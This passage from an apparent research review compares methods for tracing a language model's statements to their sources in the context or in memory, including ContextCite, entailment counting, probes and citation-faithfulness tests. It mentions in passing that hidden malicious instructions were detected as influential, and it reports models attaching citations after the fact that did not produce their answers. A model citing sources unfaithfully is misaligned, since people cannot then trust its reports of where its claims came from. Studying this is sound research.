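ContextCite handles repeated facts better because it removes many random combinations of parts from the context. It then fits a linear model that predicts the text's probability from the parts that remain, and uses each part's weight as its score. If each fact has an even chance of removal, F2 and F3 are both removed in a quarter of the trials. A plain linear fit to the example would give them scores of about 5.8 and 5.7. ContextCite also pushes small weights towards zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example,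 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Repeated facts also make such methods harder to evaluate. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) runs ContextCite on documents that contain several copies of a fact. A benchmark that accepts only one copy as the correct source would penalise a method for choosing another.

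*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each item by what it adds once all the others are known. Under this rule, two exact duplicates both score zero. That prevents a repeated instruction from looking more important than it is, but it would also leave claim 2 with no source. The rule also doesn't match the paper's own illustration, in which two people give the same directions and one of them should get the credit.

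### When the second copy is in memory

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their method to attribute a statement to no part of the context when the model had used its training instead. A low score can mean that, but it can also mean that the fact was in both the context and the training data. Removing random subsets of the context does not distinguish these cases, because the model's memory of the fact remains.

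Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three other removal methods in this situation. They trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from texts left out of the extra training. For the main test, they kept only questions that a model could answer without any passages after the extra training but not before. They used each method's scores to predict whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

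The test is particularly hard because the model could answer all these questions unaided, so removing a passage of either kind may have changed little. The models might also have seen the supposedly new passages in their original training. Still, many hypotheses in well-studied fields would pose the same difficulty.

Trinh and colleagues also treat it as a fault that the methods ranked passages differently after the extra training. But if a model has learned a fact and no longer needs the passage, a lower score correctly predicts that removing the passage will not change the text. The score would be wrong only if it were meant to measure whether the passage supports the answer.

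### Counting the claims that the context entails

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, traced facts in models' responses to their sources without using probabilities. They gave nine models up to 50 short factual sentences about a topic from Wikipedia and asked an open-ended question about it. They then split each response into single facts and used a program to judge whether those sentences entailed each one. They counted any fact that was not entailed as parametric, meaning that it came from memory.

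With 10 sentences of context, 44% of the facts were parametric on average, and with 30 or more the share settled at 33%. For GPT-4o it stayed between 31% and 33%, while for the small model Phi-3 it was still 51% with 50 sentences. No model used all the context, and GPT-4o drew mostly on the beginning of long contexts. In a smaller test that told models to use only the context, the parametric share almost disappeared, so the share of about 30% depends on the prompt's instructions.

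The figure also does not measure memory. Tao and colleagues chose well-known topics so that memory and context would agree, and the models wrote much of the same content without any context. The models could therefore have recalled some of the facts counted as contextual, while some of those counted as parametric could have been inferences from the context or mistakes.

The solar-cell hypothesis has a similar split, since the graph entails two of its three claims. But the labels for claims 1 and 3 are misleading. Claim 1 counts as contextual although the model would probably have written it without the graph, and claim 3 counts as parametric although the model's only information about its polymer comes from the graph. Misleading labels will often occur with hypotheses, because a prediction that goes beyond the evidence does not follow from it, so the method will tend to assign the newest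 part of a hypothesis to memory.

Claim-by-claim checking is better suited to finding support for a hypothesis than to tracing its origin. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about research papers, splits both the answers and the papers into claims, matches them, and shows where an answer omits claims in the papers or departs from them. This helps a scientist check a hypothesis, whatever its origin.

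The order of the papers can affect such comparisons if models favour early material. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) gives every model the same retrieved papers in the same order. This makes the models comparable, but a paper's apparent influence may still depend on its position.

### Citations attached afterwards

A model's citations may not show where its hypothesis came from, because the model can form a claim and then look for a citation that fits. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. They inserted phrases from Command R+'s answers into other documents, but did not measure how often the model would have cited those documents without the added phrases.

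Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited a passage about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

Adding words to passages that the model had received but not cited moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control rate was zero. These figures are well below the 57% for Command R+, but the studies used different models and chose the added words differently, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original statement.

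The control mattered most for passages the model had already cited for another claim. After the change, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% in the control, so the rate is less alarming than it looks on its own. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for such passages is hard to interpret without a similar control.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful, although the study could have missed differences of less than about 7 points.

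A misplaced citation does not show that the answer came from memory. The passage about Ledger was still in the prompt, so the model may have taken the answer from it and cited the wrong passage.

Models' own citations give similar results on medical text. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) compares ways of tracing clinical summaries to their sources, using an F1 score that penalises both wrong and missing sources. The models' own citations mostly scored in the low 30s out of 100. Tracing the models' attention, the internal weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones, scored between 88 and 97. But a summary is supposed to restate the record, so models rely less on memory than they do when generating a hypothesis. Attention is also more reliable in some models than in others. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B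 but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal state can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise whether a fact came from the prompt or from the model's memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did this for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They asked each model to complete a sentence with a name that it either had to recall from memory or could find only in the prompt. The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, compared with about 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers that saw only the text. The examples deliberately excluded facts that were both in the prompt and in the model's memory, so the score does not show that a probe could resolve a case like claim 1.

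In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model had seen a passage in training by comparing the model's internal state with and without the passage. Their method had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95 on nine models. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, the passages counted as seen dated from before March 2017 and the others from after January 2018, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.

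The same group's later paper, *The Attribution Blind Spot* (October 2026), used five Pythia models whose training records show exactly which passages they had seen. A related measure scored between 0.505 and 0.510, no better than guessing. This makes it doubtful that the earlier signal reflected training exposure, but it does not prove the earlier result wrong, since both the models and the measure had changed.

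The later paper had more success predicting which source a model would follow when memory and context disagreed. On 112 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, ContextCite had an AUC of 0.868, and the size of the change in the model's internal state had one of 0.960. These were short factual answers, and the method needs a pair of passages that support different answers.

### Models that hide their probabilities

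Probes require a model's weights, and the removal methods usually require token probabilities, which companies may not provide for their strongest models. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) presents a method for models whose internal states are unavailable. One of its tests removes the highest-ranked parts of the context, has the model write a new response, and measures how much the meaning changes, but generating a new response reintroduces sampling noise.

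A researcher could also estimate probabilities by counting. If claim 2 appears in 18 of 20 hypotheses written with the graph and in none of 20 written without it, the graph almost certainly made the claim more likely. A count of zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so a claim the model makes only occasionally would need more samples. Counting claims by their meaning avoids the problem of borrowed wording. It also captures the graph's effect on claim 3, because the model writes every hypothesis from the beginning.

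Claim 1 would probably appear in nearly every hypothesis under both conditions. The researcher could change F1 to name heat as the cause of degradation and see whether the model's hypotheses change to match. But Yu and colleagues point out that a match would show that the model responds to the altered fact without showing which source it used when memory and context agreed.
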